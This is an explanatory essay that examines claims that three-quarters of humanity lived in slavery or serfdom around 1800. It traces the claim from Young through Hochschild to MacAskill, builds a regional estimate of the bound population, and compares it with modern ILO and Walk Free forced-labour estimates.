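# How much of humanity lived in slavery or serfdom around 1800: the estimates and their use

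## The three-quarters claim and its sources

At the end of the eighteenth century, slavery and serfdom were lawful and ordinary across much of the world. Planters in the Americas worked enslaved Africans, Russian landlords bought and sold peasants, and African and Arab dealers supplied slaves to the Islamic world. Nobody took a census of the people living under such arrangements, so it is hard to say how many there were, but one estimate has become standard. Adam Hochschild's *Bury the Chains* (2005), a history of the British campaign against the slave trade, puts their share at "well over three-quarters of all people alive". William MacAskill, a moral philosopher at Oxford, repeated the figure in *What We Owe the Future* and its online *End Notes* (2022). His book is about what people alive today owe to those who will live in the far future, and it uses the end of slavery as an example of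 a moral change that might never have happened.

Hochschild, an American journalist and historian, makes the claim on the book's second page to show how normal bondage was when twelve men met in a London printing shop in May 1787 to campaign against the slave trade. By bondage he means "various systems of slavery or serfdom", so the figure includes both from the start. He then surveys bondage around the world. Ships carried close to 80,000 chained Africans to the New World each year. Slaves far outnumbered free people in parts of the Americas and Africa, and most of the people African chiefs and dealers sold were already slaves. African slaves lived throughout the Islamic world, and the Ottomans enslaved other peoples too. In India and elsewhere in Asia, tens of millions of farm workers were outright slaves, and debt bound other peasants to their landlords as harshly as slaves were bound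 to planters in South Carolina. Native Americans sold prisoners of war to neighbouring tribes and to Europeans. In Russia, most of the population were serfs.

Hochschild's list of examples doesn't add up to three-quarters, and he doesn't try to make it. The world then held somewhat under a billion people, so the claim implies around 700 million in bondage, but the largest number in the passage is "tens of millions". He also doesn't say that more than three-quarters of the people in any whole region were unfree. His strongest statement about a single country is that serfs were a majority in Russia, which could mean well under three-quarters. For the world average to be as high as he says, some very populous places would have to be well above it, yet he doesn't mention China, the most populous country, by name. If he calculated the fraction, he doesn't show the calculation in this passage.

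### What the word "bondage" takes in

The estimate depends largely on which conditions a writer counts as slavery or serfdom. Slaves are people held as property, whom an owner can usually buy, sell or leave to an heir. A clear example is the Codrington estate in Barbados, one of the island's largest and most profitable plantations, where the Church of England held slaves as an absentee owner.

Serfdom is a hereditary legal status that ties peasants to an estate or lord and obliges them to give labour or dues. It revived in eastern Europe from the late fifteenth century, and by the late eighteenth there were probably more serfs in Europe than ever before, according to the historians David Eltis and Stanley Engerman in *Dependence, Servility, and Coerced Labor in Time and Space*, the opening chapter of a volume of the Cambridge history of slavery. One of their examples is Scotland, where serfs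 worked in the coal mines. Valuations of a colliery there took account of the number, age and sex of its serfs, much as an American planter's papers listed slaves.

In Russia, there was little difference between serfdom and slavery. Landlords could move their peasants to new land by force, and the state could do the same with state peasants, who were bound to it and had no private lord. Eltis and Engerman think this would have been unimaginable in medieval western Europe, and they find it difficult to distinguish such a serf from a slave, either in law or in practice. The encyclopedia article *Slavery and Involuntary Servitude* likewise treats nineteenth-century Russian serfs as slaves in all but name. This similarity is the best reason for adding serfs to slaves in one total, as Hochschild does, but it is a weaker reason for including a German peasant who owed his lord some residual dues.

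Debt bondage is labour owed to a creditor until a debt is paid, often with no real prospect of release. In nineteenth-century India, one of the places where Eltis and Engerman locate it, a bonded borrower worked for the lender until the loan was repaid, and the family owed the debt if the borrower died first. Critics accused lenders of advancing so much, or charging such high interest, that nobody could ever repay them, and the arrangement could then last for life.

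Hochschild uses "bondage" to cover the slave in a Jamaican cane field, the Russian serf and the indebted Indian peasant. His three-quarters claim mentions only slavery and serfdom, but his examples include debt bondage, so it seems fair to read the figure as covering all three.

The category could also include indentured servants. Hundreds of thousands of Europeans crossed the Atlantic under such contracts, signing away several years of work in return for their passage. *Slavery and Involuntary Servitude* separates them from slaves, serfs and debt servants by how the condition begins. Indentured servants may agree to the initial terms, even if they cannot leave early, whereas the others typically inherit their status or have it forced on them. The distinction is imperfect, since a debt servant may also have begun by agreeing to a loan.

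Even hired workers are hard to classify as free. Eltis and Engerman point out that as late as 1875, English law treated a worker who broke the terms of a contract as stealing from the employer. They suggest that free labour in the modern sense, with contracts a matter for civil courts, arguably did not exist anywhere before the nineteenth century. By that standard, almost every wage earner of 1800 counts as unfree, and the unfree share of humanity easily exceeds three-quarters. The share is far smaller if only people with an owner count.

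### Drescher's "peculiar institution"

The only historian Hochschild quotes in the passage is Seymour Drescher of the University of Pittsburgh, who remarked that "freedom, not slavery, was the peculiar institution". White Southerners in the United States used "peculiar institution" as a polite name for slavery, with "peculiar" in its older sense of belonging to one particular place. Drescher applies the phrase to freedom instead, suggesting that in the eighteenth-century world personal freedom was the local exception and slavery the norm.

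The phrase contains no number. Drescher returns to the same contrast in the preface to a later book, *Abolition* (2009), again without giving a figure. He writes that varieties of slavery had existed throughout the world for thousands of years, and that people saw slavery as part of the natural order, like war and destitution. By the sixteenth century, jurists in England and France had noticed an oddity: slavery had disappeared from their own kingdoms. They held that no native-born resident could be a slave, whatever the law said elsewhere.

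Drescher's first chapter, *A Perennial Institution* (2009), opens in March 1844, when an English traveller, James Richardson, called on the governor of Mogador in Morocco as the agent of a society for abolishing slavery everywhere. The governor refused to accept Richardson's petition. He said that the Prophet had authorised the buying and selling of slaves, and that the Sultan would have his tongue cut out for considering abolition. Drescher compares this with the United States House of Representatives, which had adopted a rule in 1840 against receiving antislavery petitions.

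Drescher, then, describes how widely people accepted slavery and how few places did without it. That is good evidence for Hochschild's larger point about the odds against the campaigners, but poor evidence for the fraction of humanity in bondage, because an institution can exist nearly everywhere and still hold only a minority of people in almost every place. The United States was a slaveholding republic in 1790, for example, but enslaved people made up about 18 percent of its population, according to the figure in MacAskill's notes.

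### Young's reckoning of 1772

The English agricultural writer Arthur Young divided the world's population into the free and the enslaved in *Political Essays Concerning the Present State of the British Empire* (1772), in a section on the "present Liberties of Mankind". He put the total at 775.3 million people, of whom he counted 741.8 million as slaves and about 33.5 million, or a little over 4 percent, as free.

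His method is simple enough to follow line by line. He first takes a population for each European country from another writer's list, which gives him 125.3 million for Europe, and adds 450 million for Asia, 150 million for Africa and 50 million for America. The American figure is his own. The writer he was copying had put it about three times as high, and Young thought that must be "over the truth". Next he lists the free:

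| Young's free populations | Millions |
|---|---|
| Great Britain and Ireland | 10.1 |
| "Free Indians" in America | 10.0 |
| Holland, Switzerland and Geneva | 6.3 |
| Sweden | 3.3 |
| British America | 2.5 |
| A fifteenth part of Germany | 1.3 |
| Total | 33.5 |

Young listed the peoples he considered free, subtracted them from the world's population, and classed the remaining 741.8 million people as slaves. He never counted slaves, serfs or debtors anywhere. Nearly a third of his free population is also a guess, since he enters the ten million American Indians with the word "suppose". He knew the table was rough. He grants that readers may object to many of its particulars and says that he gives it "for the sake of proportion".

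The bigger difficulty is that Young defines slavery politically. For him, the essence of freedom is that people live under laws they have consented to, in practice through representatives, and the 741.8 million are those whom "arbitrary governments command". He considers Asia despotic "throughout", so he counts its entire population, along with everyone in France and Spain. His total therefore includes Paris bankers and Russian noblemen as well as the serfs those noblemen owned.

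Young also counts British America as free without subtracting the Africans enslaved there. He writes that in America, Spain, Portugal and France have planted despotism and "only Britain liberty". He isn't quite consistent even on his own terms. A page later he says that the people of aristocratic republics are slaves too, perhaps of the worst kind, and he is scathing about Geneva, which he has just listed as free.

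Young measured political liberty, as a patriotic Englishman of 1772 understood it, so his 96 percent is not an estimate of how many people were in bondage. This matters because Eltis and Engerman cite him, "among others", when they compare the eighteenth century with the present. The researcher Kevin Bales has estimated the modern number of slaves at 27 million, and Eltis and Engerman say that a definition of unfree status similar to his would have covered a majority of the working population in the mid-eighteenth century.

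They may well be right. They know the field as well as anyone, and their claim is more modest than Hochschild's, since it covers only a majority, and only of people who worked. But Young's table cannot support it, because he would have reached the same total even if every peasant in Asia had owned a farm outright.

The three-quarters claim may derive indirectly from his table, but 96 percent would be an odd figure to report as "well over three-quarters". Someone would have had to lower it along the way, and nothing in Hochschild's passage points to such a step.

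### How the wording and the date moved

After 2005 the fraction stayed the same, but nearly everything else in the claim changed. Hochschild himself loosened the wording in a 2013 interview with *Yes!* magazine, Christa Hillstrom's *Adam Hochschild*. "Well over" three-quarters became "roughly three-quarters", and slavery or serfdom became "some sort of servitude". He added his own impression that this probably seemed perfectly normal to 90 percent or more of the population. An interview need not be as exact as a book, but "roughly three-quarters" allows for a figure below 75 percent, which the book's wording rules out.

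Wikipedia also carried a version of the claim. A copy of its article on slavery from about 2010, hosted by the language-teaching site English Gratis under the title *Slavery*, says that about three in four of the world's people were slaves or serfs "at the beginning of the 19th century". This moves the date slightly later, which makes no important difference. A few lines earlier, the same article says there are more slaves in the early twenty-first century than at any previous time, and it gives the modern number as 12 to 27 million. Both statements can be true only if nearly all of the historical three-quarters were serfs.

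Further down that page, the article quotes David P. Forsythe, the editor of an encyclopedia of human rights, as writing that in 1649 up to three-quarters of Muscovy's peasants were serfs, and that their material lives barely differed from those of slaves. The two figures are easy to confuse, but Forsythe's covers only the peasants of one country a century and a half earlier, so it doesn't support a claim about the world in 1800.

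MacAskill brought the figure to its largest recent audience. The first chapter of his book says that in the late 1700s three in four people were "victims of some form of forced labour", against less than 1 percent now. The supporting note, number 1.21, quotes Hochschild's sentence word for word and cites nothing else for the historical half of the comparison. (For the present-day half it cites the Walk Free Foundation, a campaigning organisation that publishes estimates of modern slavery.)

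The new wording keeps Hochschild's date but replaces "bondage" with "forced labour". Bondage is a status that a serf's child has from birth, whereas forced labour is something a person does. A serf who paid his lord in grain or money and worked his own plot as he saw fit was in bondage, but was not obviously a forced labourer. Forced labour is also a category in the modern statistics, so the change makes the two halves of the sentence look more alike than they are.

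MacAskill also gives a much more careful estimate in note 0.6, which is about slavery alone. He puts the enslaved share of many farming societies at roughly 10 to 20 percent, and warns that any such figure involves "some guesswork". He supports the estimate with examples of particular societies and a list of historians. It doesn't contradict note 1.21, since note 0.6 covers thousands of years and leaves out serfs. But if a fifth of humanity was enslaved around 1800, the top of his range, then more than half must have been in serfdom, debt bondage or something similar for the total to pass three-quarters. He gives no evidence for that share in note 1.21.

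MacAskill gave the loosest version of the claim in a 2022 conversation about the book with the journalist Ezra Klein. He said that about 0.5 percent of the world's population is in "some form of slavery" today, and that in 1700 the number "was like three quarters". Matt Ball's blog post *Trends vs Numbers* (2022) quotes the exchange. This version moves the three-quarters figure back most of a century and counts everyone in it as enslaved. It sounds like a slip of the tongue, and the wording in the printed book is better.

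Ball's post shows one consequence of such slips, because it used a scene-setting sentence to calculate whether humanity has made moral progress. Ball accepted the 1700 date, multiplied three-quarters by a world population of about 600 million, and got 450 million people in slavery. He compared this with some 50 million enslaved people and 152 million child labourers today, and concluded that the number enslaved is "to a first approximation" the same as it was. A reader objected in the comments that 200 million is less than half of 450 million. The gap would have been wider with the date in MacAskill's book, since three-quarters of the world's population in 1800 is around 700 million.

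| Who | When | Share | Condition | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, 1772 | His own day | 96 percent | Subjects of arbitrary governments | A sum of population estimates |
| Hochschild, 2005 | End of the 18th century | Well over three-quarters | Slavery or serfdom | Regional examples, with no sum shown |
| Wikipedia copy, about 2010 | Beginning of the 19th century | Around three-quarters | Slaves and serfs | A footnote to another work |
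| Hochschild to Hillstrom, 2013 | About 200 years ago | Roughly three-quarters | Some sort of servitude | No source given |
| MacAskill, book, 2022 | Late 1700s | Three in four | Forced labour | Hochschild |
| MacAskill to Klein, 2022 | 1700 | "Like three quarters" | Some form of slavery | No source given |

Only the first row rests on a count, and Young counted subjects of arbitrary governments. MacAskill's printed sentence repeats Hochschild, and his remark to Klein seems to be the same figure recalled from memory. The Wikipedia sentence also repeats someone else's statement. Hochschild's page supports the fraction with a list of places and a historian's aphorism.

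## Counting slaves and serfs region by region around 1800

No historian seems to have published a critique of Hochschild's fraction or a calculation supporting it. The regional count below is therefore new, no historian has reviewed it, and several of its inputs are guesses. But the total falls so far short of three-quarters of humanity that even large errors would not make up the difference.

The share also depends on the world population, which nobody counted either. Estimates for 1800 usually fall between 900 million and a billion people, of whom 300 to 350 million lived in China. The calculation below assumes 900 million people worldwide and 320 million in China. The low world total favors Hochschild's claim, since the same number of serfs makes up a larger share of humanity. For Europe, the calculation uses 130 million, a figure from Hansen, Hung and colleagues (2023) in the university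 textbook *The European Experience*. That figure seems to leave out Russia. The other populations are conventional round numbers: 180 million in India, 80 million in Africa, 40 million in Russia, 30 million each in Southeast Asia and Japan, 25 million each in the Americas and the Ottoman lands, and 12 million in Korea.

### The evidence for each region

The best numbers come from the United States, where the federal census recorded slaves from 1790. *Background Information on Slavery in the U.S.*, a teaching resource from the City University of New York, gives 697,621 slaves in 1790 and 1,538,022 in 1820. If the number grew at a steady rate between those dates, it was about 0.9 million in 1800.

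The United States held about half of the hemisphere's slaves in 1860, according to Engerman, Sutch and Wright (2006) in *Slavery*, a chapter of a statistical handbook. Its share was smaller in 1800, because its slave population grew quickly by births while most others did not, so the 1860 share can't be used to estimate the hemisphere's total in 1800. In Brazil, about half the population was enslaved in the late eighteenth century, according to the economic historian Bucciferro (2013), who also warns that nobody knows precisely how large Brazil's population was before its first census. If it was two or three million, Brazil had 1 to 1.5 million slaves.

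The table below has only a guess for the Caribbean and Spanish America, where the count depends on the exact year. The slaves of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, revolted in 1791, France abolished slavery in its territories in 1794, and Napoleon repealed the abolition in 1802. Several hundred thousand people who were slaves in 1790 were therefore legally free in 1800.

The good figures for Russia date from the eve of emancipation in 1861, about six decades too late for this count. *The Emancipation of the Serfs in Europe* (O'Rourke, 2017) reports that private landlords then owned about 22.5 million serfs, the state 23.5 million and the crown almost 2 million. Together these serfs made up more than 80 percent of the population, which implies a total population of just under 60 million. If Russia had 40 million people around 1800, the same proportions would give 15 million private serfs and 17 million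 state and crown peasants.

Private landlords may well have held a larger share of the peasantry in 1800 than in 1861, though. Catherine the Great gave more than a million serfs to favourites at court, and O'Rourke places the height of the serf system in her reign, which ended in 1796. The table therefore allows for up to 22.5 million private serfs and reduces the number of state and crown peasants to match, keeping the Russian total at 32 million.

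For the rest of Europe, the dates when serfdom ended are easier to establish than the number of serfs. France had about a million serfs on the eve of its Revolution and none after it. Denmark freed its serfs in 1788, Switzerland in 1798, Prussia in 1807 and Austria in 1848. The count for 1800 also depends on how narrowly serfdom is defined. Hansen and colleagues reserve the term for places where a lord held the land, ran the court and could sell or transfer the peasants themselves. Outside Russia, they find it fully developed in only a few areas, such as Mecklenburg, western Pomerania, Moldavia and Wallachia, and to a lesser degree in parts of Hungary and Transylvania. Perhaps 5 million people in these areas lived under it. Adding the many Austrian and Prussian peasants who lived in what they call "subjection", under a landlord's legal authority but with more protection, might bring the number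 to 30 million.

For Africa and most of Asia there are only scattered local estimates and no totals. According to the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, slaves made up as much as a third of Korea's population in the second millennium, and a quarter to a third in some areas of Thailand and Burma. Neither figure describes a whole region in 1800, because the Korean one is a maximum over a thousand years and the Burmese one is from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The table therefore uses a third as the high figure for Korea and Southeast Asia, and also for Africa, where estimates for some states run to a third or more. For India and the Ottoman lands the range is 5 to 20 percent. Twenty percent would mean 36 million slaves in India, in line with the "tens of millions" Hochschild gives for India and elsewhere in Asia.

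| Region and group | Low, millions | High, millions | Date of evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, slaves | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1790 and 1820 | Census, interpolated |
| Brazil, slaves | 1.0 | 1.5 | Late 18th century | Estimated share of a guessed population |
| Rest of the Americas, slaves | 0.6 | 1.6 | None | Gap, filled by a guess |
| Russia, private serfs | 15 | 22.5 | About 1860 | Later national totals, scaled back |
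| Russia, state and crown peasants | 9.5 | 17 | About 1860 | Later national totals, scaled back |
| Rest of eastern and central Europe, serfs | 5 | 30 | About 1800 | Guess from where serfdom was lawful |
| Africa, slaves | 8 | 27 | Mostly 19th century | Gap, filled by 10 percent and a third |
| Ottoman lands, slaves | 1 | 5 | None | Gap, filled by 5 and 20 percent |
| India, slaves | 9 | 36 | None | Gap, filled by 5 and 20 percent |
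| India, debt bondage | 9 | 36 | None | Gap, filled by 5 and 20 percent |
| Southeast Asia, slaves | 3 | 10 | 17th to early 20th century | Local shares extended to the region |
| Korea, slaves | 0.6 | 4 | Second millennium | Guess, with the peak share as a ceiling |
| Japan | Gap | Gap | None | No figure |
| China, serfs and similar groups | 3 | 32 | Mostly 17th century | Share for one region, extended |

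Only the American row comes from a census taken close to 1800. The Russian rows start from real totals, but those date from sixty years later. All the other rows are estimates or guesses, including the two Indian rows, which matter more than any others outside Europe.

### Adding the groups together

The strictest count includes only people whom local law or custom treated as slaves. A broader count adds the serfs of private landlords, and a still broader one adds people in debt bondage and China's hereditary servile groups. The broadest also includes state peasants and anyone else who owed compulsory labour.

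| Who counts as bound | Low, millions | Share of world | High, millions | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slaves only | 24 | 3 percent | 86 | 10 percent |
| Plus private serfs | 44 | 5 percent | 139 | 15 percent |
| Plus debt bondage and hereditary servile groups | 56 | 6 percent | 207 | 23 percent |
| Plus state peasants and others owing labour | 73 | 8 percent | 322 | 36 percent |

The high total in the last row is a deliberate overcount. Besides Russia's state and crown peasants, it includes the 58 million people in Southeast Asia, Korea and Japan whom the earlier rows left out, as though each of them owed labour to a ruler. It also includes everyone in European farming. According to Hansen and colleagues, about 60 percent of Europeans lived from agriculture by the middle of the eighteenth century. Applying that share to 1800 gives 78 million people, 48 million more than the table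 has already counted. They include free farmers, such as Dutch dairy farmers and the French peasants whom the Revolution had just released from their lords. Even so, the total is 322 million, less than half of the 675 million that would make up three-quarters of humanity.

The true figure is probably well below the high column, since it could be higher only if every guess were too low. The low column may be too low, because it includes nobody outside Russia in the last step and puts debt bondage in India at only 5 percent. A total between a tenth and a quarter of humanity seems reasonable, but the evidence is too thin to narrow that range.

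MacAskill's range of 10 to 20 percent, from note 0.6, is higher than the figure in the first row of this table because it concerns societies with many slaves. The table divides by everyone alive, including the Chinese and the western Europeans, who had few slaves at home. MacAskill's range also leaves out serfs, and a country with no legal slaves can still hold most of its people in bondage. Russia abolished formal slavery in 1723 because, according to O'Rourke, too many serfs were selling themselves into slavery to escape taxes and military service.

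Adding serfs still leaves the total far short of three quarters of humanity. If 20 percent of the world had been enslaved, that would be 180 million people, more than twice the high figure above. Adding Russia's 32 million peasants and 30 million serfs elsewhere in Europe would bring the total to 242 million, or 27 percent. Another 433 million people would have to come from debt bondage and similar conditions, and too few people lived outside China to make that plausible.

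### Why China decides the result

If China held exactly a third of humanity and none of its people were in bondage, the world share in bondage could be no more than two-thirds, even if everyone else was bound. To reach three-quarters, a quarter of the Chinese would have to be in bondage too. China's population alone is therefore enough to rule out the claim only if more than three-quarters of the Chinese, not just a majority, were legally free.

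That threshold depends on the population estimates. If China had 300 million people in a world of a billion, a sixth of the Chinese would have to be in bondage. If it had 320 million in a world of 900 million, the share would be 30 percent. These figures all assume that nobody outside China was free, which is absurd. If the 80 million or so people of western and southern Europe are counted as free, more than half of China's population would have to be in bondage.

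China had a great many serfs. The historian Christoph Hess writes in *The forgotten Chinese serfs who picked tea for Victorian England* that they owed their masters labour, could not leave their plots, needed permission to marry and passed their status on to their children. Masters could sell them. One contract from 1580 disguises the sale of an eleven-year-old boy as a marriage and lists the price as betrothal gifts. Of forty such sales Hess has collected, eighteen involved children under fifteen. He thinks early modern China probably had more coerced labourers than any other country.

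He also puts serfs at around 20 to 30 percent of the population in the middle and lower Yangzi Valley. If 30 percent of all Chinese had still been serfs in 1800, they would have numbered 96 million. The three-quarters claim would then be just about possible, but only if everyone outside China was also in bondage.

But the proportion applies to one part of the country, and mainly to an earlier time. Serfdom in the Yangzi region declined suddenly in the late seventeenth century. As the Ming dynasty collapsed, serfs across eastern and southern China rose up, went to their masters' houses and demanded the contracts that bound them. In the lowlands, serfs and free tenants grew rice in much the same way, so a peasant could move from one status to the other with little difficulty. Serfdom lasted longer in highland districts such as Qimen, where serfs did specialised and dangerous work, cutting timber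 and picking tea on steep slopes.

The figure of 32 million in the table is generous, because it assumes that a third of the Chinese lived in the Yangzi region, that 30 percent of the people there were serfs, and that nothing had changed by 1800. The low figure, 3 million, is simply 1 percent of China's population.

Nobody can make a much better estimate, because the serfs do not appear in official records. The law allowed only government officials to own them, so merchants and ordinary landlords passed theirs off as in-laws or adopted sons. Hess has instead gathered about 1,500 observations from local histories, contracts and diaries, but these sources survive too unevenly for him to estimate how common serfdom was. There may have been many more hidden serfs than the table allows for, but Hochschild's figure could be right only if they were a majority of the country's population.

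The Yongzheng Emperor's reforms also suggest that legal bondage was shrinking before 1800. Between 1723 and 1730 he removed the hereditary "base" status of several groups, including families of musicians in the north and bondservants in Huizhou, the prefecture that contained Qimen. The edicts are poor evidence of numbers, since there is no reliable count of the people they freed, and serfdom in Qimen survived despite them well into the twentieth century.

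### Where free labour begins

These counts assume that one can tell a free person from an unfree one, which the historian Alessandro Stanziani disputes in *Bondage*. He argues that the usual contrast between free workers in the West and serfs in the East treats as universal a boundary that people at the time did not draw so sharply. On his account, Russian peasants were much less bound than historians usually suppose, and Russian laws and estate papers called them "peasants" or "rural population", not serfs, until the 1840s. Like Eltis and Engerman, he also thinks Western wage earners were less free than the contrast implies.

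Historians of Russia disagree about this, even over how to translate single words. Stanziani describes a dispute over *kholop*, a type of Russian bondsman, which one scholar translated as "servant" and Richard Hellie as "slave". O'Rourke's view of Russia is nearly the opposite of Stanziani's. He calls Russian serfdom a form of chattel slavery, in which owners could sell serfs away from their families, flog them or send them to Siberia, and he points out that the emperors often used the Russian word for slavery.

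The disagreement has little effect on the world total, though it matters greatly for the history of Russia. If Stanziani is right and none of Russia's peasants belong in the count, the total falls by 32 million, or less than 4 percent of humanity. His point about Western workers could add more people, but most of the world's population was neither Russian nor Western.

Even without a clear boundary between freedom and bondage, a fraction is meaningful if the count states its threshold, as each row of the second table does. The rows range from slaves alone to everyone who owed forced labour, so readers can choose the one that fits their own definition of bondage. Stanziani himself allows that sharp distinctions may be useful for analysis, though he finds that they don't match what people did.

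The Global Collaboratory on the History of Labour Relations, begun in 2007 at a research institute in Amsterdam, tries to count in this way for five dates, including 1800. *The Global Collaboratory on the History of Labour Relations, 1500-2000* (Hofmeester, Lucassen and colleagues, 2015) explains how the project classifies people. Researchers first separate those who can work from those who can't, then ask whether each person works for a household, a ruler or the market. Finer categories record how free the work is. A serf who earns wages for part of the year can have two entries, and the one that takes up more hours is the main one. The categories include women and children and have to add up to the whole population, so researchers can't list only striking examples.

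The project's catalogue has regional datasets on England, Goa, island Southeast Asia and India in 1800, but they do not provide a world total. The Indian dataset would be especially valuable here because India is the largest gap outside China. However, Lucassen and Stapel report in *India 1800, 1900, 2000* that its figures for 1800 cover only the Deccan, in the south of the country.

Some historians make a narrower claim that sounds similar to Hochschild's. In *Slave Labour*, a survey of historical research, Manning writes that slaves appear to have outnumbered wage labourers until the later nineteenth century. In a footnote he calls this an assumption and says he knows of no serious attempt to compare the two groups, whether for single countries or for the world. The claim may well be true, but it would not show that most people were in bondage, because wage labourers were also a minority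 in 1800. Most people were peasants who worked their own or rented land with their families, and the comparison leaves them out.

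## Comparison with present-day estimates of forced labour

The second half of MacAskill's comparison, that less than 1 percent of people are in forced labour today, holds up much better than the first. In a note in *What We Owe The Future*, he gives the modern number as 40.3 million people, about 0.5 percent of the world population, and explains that this includes forced marriage. Forced labour alone accounted for 24.9 million people, or about 0.34 percent, as Human Rights First's *A Closer Look at the New Global Estimates* (2017) reported. His sentence mentions only forced labour, so he could have used this smaller number and the claim would still have been true.

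The 40.3 million figure is an estimate for 2016 by Walk Free and the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), a later edition they produced with the International Organization for Migration (IOM), estimates that 49.6 million people were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021, of whom 27.6 million were in forced labour and 22 million in forced marriages. The total was about 0.64 percent of the world population, and people in forced labour alone were about 0.35 percent.

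This was still the newest global estimate in December 2026. A document the three organisations published in September 2025 explains how they arrived at the 2021 numbers but contains no new count. Walk Free's *Global findings* page still leads with 49.6 million. *Trafficking and Modern Slavery* (Westerby 2026), an article for a Catholic migration organisation, also gives about 50 million and adds that the number has kept rising in recent years. That may be true, but there is no global estimate for any year after 2021 to support it.

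### From interviews to a global total

The United Nations' *Modern slavery is on the rise* notes that modern slavery is an umbrella term with no legal definition. The ILO, Walk Free and IOM use it for exploitation that a person cannot refuse or leave because of threats, violence, deception, abuse of power or other coercion. A 1930 ILO convention legally defines forced labour as work that is exacted "under the menace of any penalty" and that the worker has not offered voluntarily.

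*Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (ILO, Walk Free and IOM, 2025) describes how the researchers used that definition to produce an estimate. Between 2017 and 2020, the polling company Gallup interviewed 77,914 people in 68 countries about themselves and their immediate families, which gave information on 628,598 people. Interviewers asked whether anyone in the family had ever had to work against their will, for instance to repay a debt or "for a master or as a slave". If so, they asked what had kept that person from leaving.

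The researchers counted an adult as a forced labourer only if the work was involuntary, someone had imposed or threatened a penalty, and it had happened in the previous five years. They did not treat poverty as a penalty. They also counted people who refused to answer the key questions, reasoning that they might fear reprisals.

The interviews identified 2,990 such adults. Many had been in forced labour for only part of the five years, so the researchers used the average duration to work out how many were in it on a given day. In their example, five out of twelve people are in forced labour at some point, for an average of three-fifths of the period, so three are in it at any one time.

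People reported 15.6 cases of forced labour per thousand for themselves, but only 3.1 for brothers and sisters and 1.6 for children. They may not have known what had happened to their relatives, or may have exaggerated their own experiences. The researchers gave people's reports about themselves three-quarters of the weight, simply because that is midway between half and all. With the raw rates, using half or all instead would change the result by roughly a quarter.

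For countries without a usable survey, the researchers predicted the rate of forced labour from each country's region and share of migrant workers. They used other sources for forced commercial sexual exploitation and for children, because the interviews had found too few cases. From records of trafficking victims who had received help, they estimated that about 77 women were in such exploitation for every 100 in other forced labour. They multiplied their survey estimate for women by that ratio, and did the same for men and children with other ratios. They added up documented cases of forced labour imposed by governments, such as abuses of prison labour and conscription.

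| Part of the 2021 estimate | Millions | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in private forced labour outside the sex trade | 16.0 | Surveys in 68 countries |
| Adults in forced commercial sexual exploitation | 4.6 | Survey estimate times a ratio from case records |
| Children in private forced labour outside the sex trade | 1.3 | Survey estimate times a ratio from case records |
| Children in commercial sexual exploitation | 1.7 | Estimate for other child labourers times a second ratio |
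| Forced labour imposed by states | 3.9 | Documented cases |
| Forced marriage | 22.0 | Surveys in 75 countries |

### How far the number could be wrong

The countries with usable surveys of forced labour have only 37.4 percent of the world's population. China had no survey, and the researchers discarded the results from India and Pakistan as too fragile. China and India are the largest gaps in the modern estimate, as they are in the count for 1800.

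The researchers tested their predictions by leaving out one surveyed country at a time and predicting its number from the others. The typical error was 94 percent of the average country's estimate, so the method is nearly useless for a single country. The world total changed by only about 1.2 percent, but this test cannot show whether China, which had no survey, resembles the countries that did. ILO, Walk Free and IOM warn that their small margins of error may give "a false sense of precision".

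The interview method may also affect the estimates. The face-to-face surveys from before the Covid-19 pandemic imply about 19 million adults in private forced labour outside the sex trade, while the later telephone surveys imply fewer than 11 million. The two sets cover different countries, and the pandemic ended some forced labour, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the change in interview method.

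The estimate is too low because the surveys left out displacement camps and countries in severe conflict, where the risk is probably higher. Walby and Francis (2024), in *Improving the Estimate of Trafficking in Human Beings and Modern Slavery*, also object to the victim records used for the ratios. They prefer records from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which they consider more complete and less volatile, and find that these would raise the total by 32 percent, to about 65 million people, or 0.84 percent of humanity. They also cite critics with deeper doubts, such as Gallagher, who argues that Walk Free overstates the reliability of its data and that its methods are too speculative to produce robust estimates.

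The true share could be above 1 percent if unsurveyed countries have much higher rates than the model predicts. A 2009 study in Haiti found one of the highest rates of any national survey, estimating that 225,000 children, or 2.3 percent of the whole population, were in domestic slavery and similar exploitation. If every country without a usable survey had that rate, those countries would contain about 112 million victims, or 1.4 percent of humanity. MacAskill's "less than 1 percent" would then be wrong, but the share would still be far below a tenth.

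The Haitian figure comes from "Unlocking the Statistics of Slavery", an article in *Chance* in which Kevin Bales recounts earlier attempts to count modern slaves. In the 1990s he used news reports, government records and charities' tallies to produce the estimate of 27 million that Eltis and Engerman use. Walk Free extrapolated from a handful of unrelated surveys to reach 29.8 million in its first index, in 2013. Its figure rose to 35.8 million a year later, after seven new national surveys, but the increase is not evidence that six million more people had fallen into slavery.

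The rise from 40.3 to 49.6 million needs similar care. The estimate for forced marriage grew by 6.6 million between 2016 and 2021. When ILO, Walk Free and IOM recalculated it using only the countries in the earlier edition, it grew by just 1.2 million, so about four-fifths of the increase came from surveying more countries. The increase in adult forced labour outside the sex trade holds up better. With the old method and the old countries, it is 2.2 million out of 3.0 million. (The document prints 2.7 million, but its own subtraction gives 2.2.)

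### Legal status then, coercion now

The count for 1800 is based on legal or customary status, so it includes a serf whose lord rarely interfered with him and a slave's newborn baby. The modern count includes people who reported coercion, or whose relatives reported it for them, regardless of their legal status. It excludes children under five, and most of the people in it are legally free.

Slavery and serfdom have almost disappeared if they are defined by legal or customary status, as in the estimates for 1800. Slavery is now illegal in every country. The United Nations notes that some old forms of slavery survive in local beliefs and customs, but it gives no number for them. A count of people still held in slavery or serfdom by custom would be small, but not zero.

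The modern test is harder to apply to 1800. Many slaves and serfs would clearly meet it, since they worked under threat of punishment and could not leave. The ILO's guidelines list birth into slavery or bonded labour as one way work can be involuntary. Serfs who only paid dues might not meet the test, and a survey that relies on people to report coercion could miss anyone who took their condition for granted.

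But the modern test would also include many people whom the count for 1800 classes as free. The most common form of coercion today is withholding wages to stop a worker from leaving, which affects 36 percent of people in forced labour. Another fifth have faced threats of dismissal that exploited their vulnerability. Many servants, sailors and apprentices in 1800 worked under conditions at least as harsh. A survey applying the modern test to the world in 1800 might therefore have found more forced labour than the legal categories suggest, and it is hard to believe it would have found less than 1 percent.

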